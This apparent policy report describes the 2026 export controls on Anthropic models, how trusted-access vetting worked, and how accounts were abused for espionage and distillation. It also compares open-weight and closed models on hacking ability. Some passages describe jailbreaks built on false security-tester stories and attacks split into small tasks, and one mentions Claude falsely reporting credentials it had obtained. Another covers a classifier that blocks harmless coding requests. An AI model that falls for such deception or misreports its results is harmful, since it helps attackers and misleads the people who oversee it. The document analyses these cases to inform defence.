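Lutnick's directive was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export license. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the legal publication Just Security. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

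Mayer Brown considers the department's use of these powers unprecedented. An earlier AI rule covered model weights (the trained parameters), whereas Lutnick appeared to control the model itself. He also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. Finally, the license requirement applied to every foreign person, while the military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries.

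Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the order within weeks. This probably gave the company most of what it wanted from the court and made a ruling on the department's authority less likely.

Two Democratic and two Republican House members also questioned the order in a June 18 letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Kessler told the July hearing that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications,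 but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department was therefore able to stop a model's use worldwide with less outside review than a license application receives.

### How the department eased the order

On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, to resume using Mythos 5 without a license. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that he listed them in an annex to his letter and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he could change the list "at any time". He controlled the list for four days.

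On June 30 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems itself, work with officials on standards for later models and tell them about any malicious use (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Lutnick could still reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

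Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the settlement also inconvenienced ordinary programmers.

### The executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to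 the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The 30 days come before trusted partners get the model, so the framework could delay access for vetted defenders as well as the public. Trump also told the Homeland Security Department to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. That could help the small organizations that the companies' own programs have tended to reach last.

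The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. But officials still have powers under other laws, and Lutnick used one of them on June 12.

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. Two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, the first such request to an American AI company before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI began the preview on June 26. It had not expected officials to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

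Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. But The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman's account is more convincing because it matches Axios's reporting and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's power to his own employees.

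After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced on July 7 that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. A White House official denied clearing the release, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). This was legally correct, but at the July hearing Kessler warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if companies don't follow the route in Trump's order. OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It said the process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad, among others.

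### Officials inside the vetting programs

In April, federal agencies had to apply for access themselves. OpenAI showed GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 government cyber defenders in Washington, and agencies that wanted it went through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). By October, the government was also helping to vet other applicants by joining Anthropic's review for Specialized Access, the tier for authorized attacks on critical systems. The government's help is easiest to justify for this tier, because a government that regulates power grids and banks is well placed to find out whether an operator agreed to a test attack.

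The government also worked with Anthropic to enroll biology researchers. Lutnick withdrew the June controls two months before Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to some US organizations, so that limit seems to have come from cooperation between the company and the government rather than from a license requirement.

OpenAI's arrangements after July look more independent of the government. According to its published steps for joining Daybreak, OpenAI and Persona review applicants. OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind to US customers until September, but its published criteria concerned the applicants themselves.

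### Allied governments and foreign firms

The June order cut off Mythos 5 for all of Glasswing's members abroad, and the June 26 exemption restored it only to US institutions. On June 30, with the controls gone, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other American and international partners. Consumers abroad could use Fable 5 from July 1, but the power companies and hospitals there that Anthropic had chosen for their importance were still waiting for Mythos 5.

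Britain had been closer to the process than most allies. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and had received GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate in April. That month OpenAI also briefed the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The June order still covered British users because it applied to every foreign national.

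European officials and other allies told Semafor that they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI.

### Should governments vet applicants?

The argument for official vetting is that companies' checks are weak against foreign intelligence services, whose applicants can have genuine papers. Governments, by contrast, may know from their own intelligence that an applicant's employer works for a hostile state. In the nearest public example, Semafor reported that US officials worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider.

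Lutnick and Kessler came closest to making this argument, but they described the risk that models would reach foreign military intelligence, not what the government knew about particular customers. The June order was not based on such knowledge, since it treated a Canadian paralegal and a Chinese intelligence officer alike. The argument supports checking individual applicants much better than it supports the order.

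Critics objected mainly to how the government used its power. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at the July hearing that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. The policy researcher Andrew Reddie called export controls a "blunt tool" in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). They were designed for goods, software and technical information that cross borders, whereas these models stay in the United States and people abroad use them remotely.

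The European complaint is that a safety check can become an instrument of foreign and industrial policy. Whatever officials intended, the June 26 list gave American institutions a defensive tool that their foreign counterparts couldn't use. The government also had a political dispute with Anthropic, which had refused earlier in 2026 to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and had been put on a national security blacklist. The government restricted OpenAI too, with which it had no such dispute on record, and this is evidence against the June order being simple retaliation. But Lutnick acted by private letter and didn't publish his evidence, so outsiders could not easily rule out retaliation.

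Anthropic believes that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would resolve most of the objections from American companies and members of Congress. A hospital in Europe would benefit less, because its access would still depend on another country's government.

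## How impostors and fake accounts got through

Vetting works only on people who apply, and in most of the misuse that Anthropic has made public, the users had not applied to any program. They lied to an ordinary version of Claude about their jobs, opened accounts under false names, or used keys they had stolen from paying customers. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can rarely check its figures or its claims about who was responsible.

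### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, though it sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work.

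The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. They also split the attack into technical tasks that each looked routine on their own, much like the decomposition attacks Wybitul describes. Claude had been trained to refuse harmful requests, but it had no way to check the operators' story. Anthropic reports no check of their identities or employers. The Cyber Verification Program, which asks for evidence of both, opened the following spring.

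The group's sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. At the attack's peak, Claude was carrying out several operations a second, which no human tester could do. Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and warning affected organizations. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier, but it did not list identity checks among the changes.

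An identity check might have stopped GTG-1002, unless its operators had genuine identity documents. Some attackers already have a suitable background for trusted access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly 50 organizations. Two of its members were university students. One had been an intern at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. He could have given a reviewer proof of experience. His location would have been a better reason to refuse him, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

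### Fake accounts for copying Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. To get around Anthropic's block on access from China, they used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

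The regional block was in force, but Anthropic had no check that reliably tied each account to a real person. It said fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programs and startup organizations, and it tightened verification for all three. People were therefore already posing as security researchers to get accounts. Anthropic didn't say whether the research programs reduced any safeguards, and the Cyber Verification Program had not yet opened, so it's unclear whether impostors got a less restricted model.

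Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. A single prompt might look harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and saw the company move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release.

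None of the three companies had responded publicly when the news site TechInformed covered the story. Anthropic has an interest in making the accusations, since it competes with the companies and cites distillation as a reason for export controls on chips. But OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek, telling the House Select Committee on China that the company's employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, Just Security reported.

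In its September report, Anthropic attributed further campaigns using fake accounts to seven Chinese developers. The table lists Anthropic's own counts, which cover different periods.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Fake accounts in the September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million (May–July) | More than 3,500 at the peak |
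| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May–July) | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) | No figure |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | More than 1,500 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | No figure |
| SenseTime | None | No figure | No figure |

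The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but the bans had clearly not stopped the practice. Alibaba was using one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and when Anthropic banned it, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

An ID check at sign-up would have made these networks more expensive to run. Under a rule like OpenAI's, which lets a person verify only one account, a network of 5,000 would need documents from 5,000 people. Two of the developers had ways around such a check. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. Business records would confirm that the shell company exists, so a reviewer would also have to ask who owns it, as American chip suppliers must now ask about some data centers' customers. SenseTime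 bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which didn't require an account.

Sometimes the person asking the question didn't know that Claude was answering. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers. One of these customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, was analyzing surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic could not have identified this user by checking the account holder, however thoroughly.

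Anthropic may now require identity verification when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail. This partly explains why Claude users get unpredictable ID requests. Anthropic also changed the model to show only a summary of its reasoning, which makes a stolen transcript less useful for training.

Safeguards on the model itself seem to have deterred one developer. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after Anthropic's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, even though no one knew who was asking. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

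### Stolen keys and resellers

An attacker who uses a stolen API key benefits from whatever checks its owner passed. In spring 2026, according to Anthropic, a French-speaking activist used stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. The activist switched between keys, which hid the attacks among the owners' normal requests. In another case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

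These cases confirm Avivah Litan's warning that criminals would use a legitimate customer's credentials. Providers lacked a way to tell the customer from the thief after issuing the key. Anthropic's security program now requires members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to use a hardware key. A seven-day limit could have cut the three-week case to a week, unless the thief still had access to the victim's systems and could steal the next API key. But these rules cover only program members, and criminals also collect keys from many ordinary customers.

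Resellers create a similar problem because one account can serve many people. The chikungunya grant application that Claude's classifier blocked in May 2026 came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't operate. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the networks. The platform's operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Another reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block it because the project focused on weakening the virus. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

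There is less evidence about accounts whose owners have passed an ID check. No sales of ID-verified AI accounts seem to have been publicly confirmed, but criminals have obtained verified accounts elsewhere. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that automated identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces and saved the accounts for later. The group also tricked people into completing genuine checks on lookalike sites, then took over their verified sessions. AI companies that rely on similar document checks have reason to expect the same tactics.

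### The Mythos Preview leak

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it (summarized in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed where Anthropic hosted the model, helped by information about the company's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Bloomberg said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access when it published the report.

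The leak is only partly confirmed. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings.

If Bloomberg's account is right, Anthropic's choice of Glasswing members did not contribute to the leak, because the group got access through a vendor. Anthropic had presumably approved the contractor for some work, but the vendor's environment did not limit the model to people approved to use it. Monitoring also seems to have failed, since the group had been using the model for about two weeks when the story appeared. Anthropic has not announced any changes in response. The access controls it introduced in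 October apply to program members, and it hasn't said whether vendors must meet the same standard.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. This is a good reason not to assume that a short list of organizations means few users. Lindner also claimed that China must already have breached the model, but he was guessing. In September Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable. This fits Bloomberg's description of the group, though Anthropic could report only what it had detected.

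Anthropic says criminal groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programs. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

### Why monitoring matters as much as the check

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. An identity check stops 80 of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the other 99,900. The program admits 20 malicious users and refuses 4,995 honest people. Of the 94,925 people admitted, about 0.02% are malicious, compared with 0.1% of applicants.

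The check stopped four-fifths of the malicious users, but it also refused about 62 honest users for each malicious one it stopped. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Malicious users admitted | Honest applicants refused | Malicious share of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 4,995 | 0.02% |
| Check stops only 50 of the 100 | 50 | 4,995 | 0.05% |
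| Check stops 95 of the 100 | 5 | 4,995 | 0.005% |
| Check wrongly refuses 1% | 20 | 999 | 0.02% |
| 1,000 applicants are malicious, and the check stops 80% | 200 | 4,950 | 0.2% |
| Each malicious applicant can try three times with new papers | About 49 | 4,995 | 0.05% |

A company could refuse far fewer honest applicants with little effect on the share of members who are malicious, provided the check still caught as many impostors. Repeated attempts affect that share much more. An applicant with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. A rule that ties each document to one account therefore helps only if new documents are hard to get.

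The 20 malicious users who get in are also unlikely to be typical of the original 100. The check stops careless criminals more easily than intelligence officers with genuine identity documents, so those 20 may be the most capable.

Monitoring reduces the number again. If it catches 80% of the malicious members before they do serious harm, four remain. To get the same result without monitoring, the check would have to stop 96 of the 100. The general formula is

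malicious users left = malicious applicants × (1 − share the check stops) × (1 − share monitoring catches)

Halving the share that either safeguard misses has the same effect, so a company should improve whichever it can improve more cheaply.

The harm from malicious users also depends on how quickly the company bans them. Suppose each one does the same harm every day until banned. If an identity check lets through 20 of 100 malicious users and each is banned after 30 days, the total is 600 days of misuse. If there is no check but all 100 are banned after three days, the total is 300 days. In this case fast monitoring prevents more harm than the check, as long as banned users cannot return.

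Monitoring also makes mistakes. If it flagged 1% of the 94,905 honest members and 16 of the malicious ones, investigators would have to review about 965 accounts to find those 16, and automatic bans would mostly hit innocent people. The identity check helps by reducing the number of accounts to watch and giving investigators a name to start from.

Companies find much of the misuse of their models after users have gained access. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026, and found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The figure doesn't include any accounts it missed.

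### No confirmed case of a vetted member's misuse

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a vetted member of a cyber or biology program deliberately misusing their access. That is mildly encouraging, because Anthropic has published detailed accounts of other misuse and would probably have noticed a large, noisy campaign by one of its own members. It is weaker evidence against quiet misuse, because a member could use an approved model to find a flaw and then exploit it elsewhere, where the AI company would see nothing. A company that did catch a member might also tell the police and the victim but not the public.

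The numbers are also too small to support firm conclusions, so a program with no publicly known malicious members could still have a useless check. Suppose a program had 3,000 members and its check had achieved nothing, so that 0.1% of members were malicious, the same share as among applicants in the invented example. The program would have about three malicious members on average. If each had a 50% chance of becoming publicly known, there would still be about a 22% chance that the public had heard of none.

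Most of the programs are also new. Anthropic's September report covers activity up to August 2026, before the company opened Mythos to individuals and small testing firms in October.

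## Open-weight models that offer similar capability with no checks

Trusted-access programs can't restrict people who download an open-weight model, so much of their value depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones and on how defenders use that time. In cybersecurity, open models trailed closed ones by roughly four to seven months in 2026. By the end of August, one open model could write browser exploits about as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April.

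### How far behind open models are

The most detailed public measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) released in June. For each, it found the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

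One set of tests had 70 short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, reverse engineering, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. A technically minded person with little security experience could usually solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest typically need more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

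The other test was a simulated break-in called The Last Ones. A model starts with access to a small company network of about 20 machines and has to work through 32 steps to take it over. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

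AISI estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It cautions that the study covers only hacking and does not predict whether open models would reproduce the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

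Safeguards barely interfered with the tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, usually in reverse engineering, and AISI got around this by asking again. The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, a full-length attempt at the simulated break-in cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

The research organization Epoch AI estimated that open models lag closed ones by about four months in general ability. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared the best open and closed models since January on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap was eight points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimate the previous October was three months, so the general lag had grown slightly, while AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk.

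Other estimates mostly fall in the same range. In an assessment finished on July 8, CAISI, the US government's testing body, judged GLM-5.2 similar in hacking to Opus 4.6 and similar overall to GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025 (CAISI, 2026). Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a hacking-only version of Epoch's index and estimated that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. In December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used an estimate of four to six months, which it credited to AISI, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

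| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May 29 | General ability | About 4 months |
| CAISI | July 8 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | July 8 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 16 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| NCSC, citing AISI | December | Open models generally, hacking | 4–6 months |

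All of these estimates could understate the gap. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can train on public questions, or on questions much like them, which would make open models look closer to closed ones if their developers did it more. The post also cautions that people who run private tests often use outside hosts to protect their questions, and some hosts run open models badly, which would make the gap look too wide. AISI uses its own hacking tasks, so training on public questions affects its study less than an index that draws on public tests.

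### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Adding AISI's lag to that date suggests that an open model should catch up between early August and early November. In June, Andrew Strait of AISI warned that open models could soon have abilities like those of Mythos (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

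Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. The first open model reported to do so was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which completed it before the window opened. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. TechInformed confirmed that Moonshot later released the weights.

Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is weak evidence that it equals the strongest American models. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for those models, two of which completed the range in six and seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 component, it never reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 flaws.

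GLM-5.3 came much closer on that test. Zhipu announced the model on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A month after the weights came out, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said on Anthropic's behalf, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that open models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had not done so in any.

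Anthropic sells restricted access to models that compete with open ones, so it benefits when people believe open models are dangerous. But its conclusion also implies that its own lead lasted less than five months, which a company wouldn't invent to impress customers. CAISI, which has no product to sell, had already on September 17 rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

Other evidence is less favorable to GLM-5.3. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multistage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model (Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026)). Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models since GPT-5.2, which is eight months older. Lee and Barry's lag of six to seven months, if counted from the August release, would put GLM-5.3 level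 with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

In a separate test with flaws planted in open-source code, Irregular found that code GLM-5.3 had memorized contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined. V8 is open source too, so memorization may have raised scores on ExploitBench. Closed models also memorize code, so this doesn't necessarily distort the comparison with Mythos Preview, but both scores may overstate what the models could do to unfamiliar software. However, Anthropic's researchers worked with GLM-5.3 to find several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combine them into an exploit that let a malicious web page read files on the visitor's computer.

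An open model probably matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits by late August, near the start of the window, but had not clearly matched it at carrying out a long attack unaided. When Anthropic opened the Mythos family to individual defenders on October 6, anyone could have been running GLM-5.3 for more than a month.

Several security companies had claimed rough parity much earlier. The security firm Aisle said in June that its system, which combines AI models with its own software, was beating Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Aisle sells that system, so its claim remains unproven until someone else repeats the tests. But the claim isn't absurd, because a defender or attacker with good techniques can get more from a weaker model than a plain benchmark suggests. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with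 Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits its results to both a more capable model and much better techniques for steering many copies of it and filtering out their mistakes.

Headlines about GLM-5.2 deserve the same caution, because CAISI found that it was well behind the strongest closed models, including Opus 4.8, at hacking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described its ability to carry out tasks on its own as rivaling that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at about half the cost.

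### The closed models moved on

While open developers were catching up with the April models, closed developers released much stronger ones. AISI built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with up-to-date protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards off, took control of the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

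AISI listed many reasons why this doesn't prove that AI can break into any well-defended company. Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had switched off one of Windows' main defenses for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

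Haigh expects open models to have comparable hacking ability during 2027. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, so his estimated lag of four to six months would put the date between January and early March.

### Biology

Much less is known about open models in biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models outperform people with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and fixing failed experiments. It also estimated that open models in general are four to eight months behind closed ones. There seems to be no public study of open models in biology like AISI's study of hacking, and AISI says its hacking results do not carry over to other fields.

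Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, so a developer considering an open release has to ask what others could turn it into. OpenAI tried to estimate this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat, gave the model web access, and rewarded it for doing the tasks well.

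The altered gpt-oss still fell short of OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's High threshold for biology. It was at most slightly better than open models that other developers had already released. OpenAI counted both findings in favor of releasing gpt-oss.

The comparison with o3 is reassuring about gpt-oss but provides little evidence about later models. The comparison with existing open models can miss gradual increases in capability. A release that adds little to what people can already download does little harm by itself, but if every developer reasons this way, open models can become much more capable without any single release adding much.

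Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, about level with GPT-5's 150.0. Open models have therefore caught up with the kind of system that barely helped novices in the 2025 laboratory trial. That result is some reassurance about current open models, but not about one with the biology skills Anthropic describes in Claude Fable 5. If open models trail in biology by the same four to eight months as they do in general, such a model would arrive between October 2026 and February 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and no public test seems to show that such a model exists yet.

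Another approach is to keep an open model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of this text, over ten times as much as models protected by the usual methods. They were no worse at unrelated tasks.

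The filtered models lacked the relevant knowledge, but they could reason from it when the researchers put it into the prompt, as a search tool would. Most people who misuse a model will have a search engine. The models were also far smaller than GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, and nobody has shown publicly that a larger model couldn't piece the missing facts together from ordinary biology. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

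Later results were less encouraging for models trained on DNA sequences instead of text. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, studied models whose makers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. In some cases, fine-tuning quickly restored the missing ability. Filtering may therefore work better for textbook knowledge than for patterns that a model can infer from related organisms.

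Filtering is also voluntary. The US government's voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models reportedly does not cover open ones yet, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Most of the leading open models come from Chinese developers anyway.

### Attackers can switch, and so can defenders

A criminal who can download a capable model has no reason to submit a passport to an identity-verification service such as Persona. The only dishonest people still applying to a trusted-access program are those who need something the open models can't do, and the others use open models, where nobody keeps logs. Saxe makes the strongest version of this case in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He describes a criminal economy with many specialists, in which no single task holds everyone back, so a fairly good private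 assistant could speed up nearly all of it. He imagines one person managing a team of hacking agents that break into networks and spread through them.

Losing usage logs may matter as much as losing refusals. Anthropic was able to detect the espionage group GTG-1002 and warn its victims because the group used Claude on Anthropic's servers. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, no AI company would have seen the activity.

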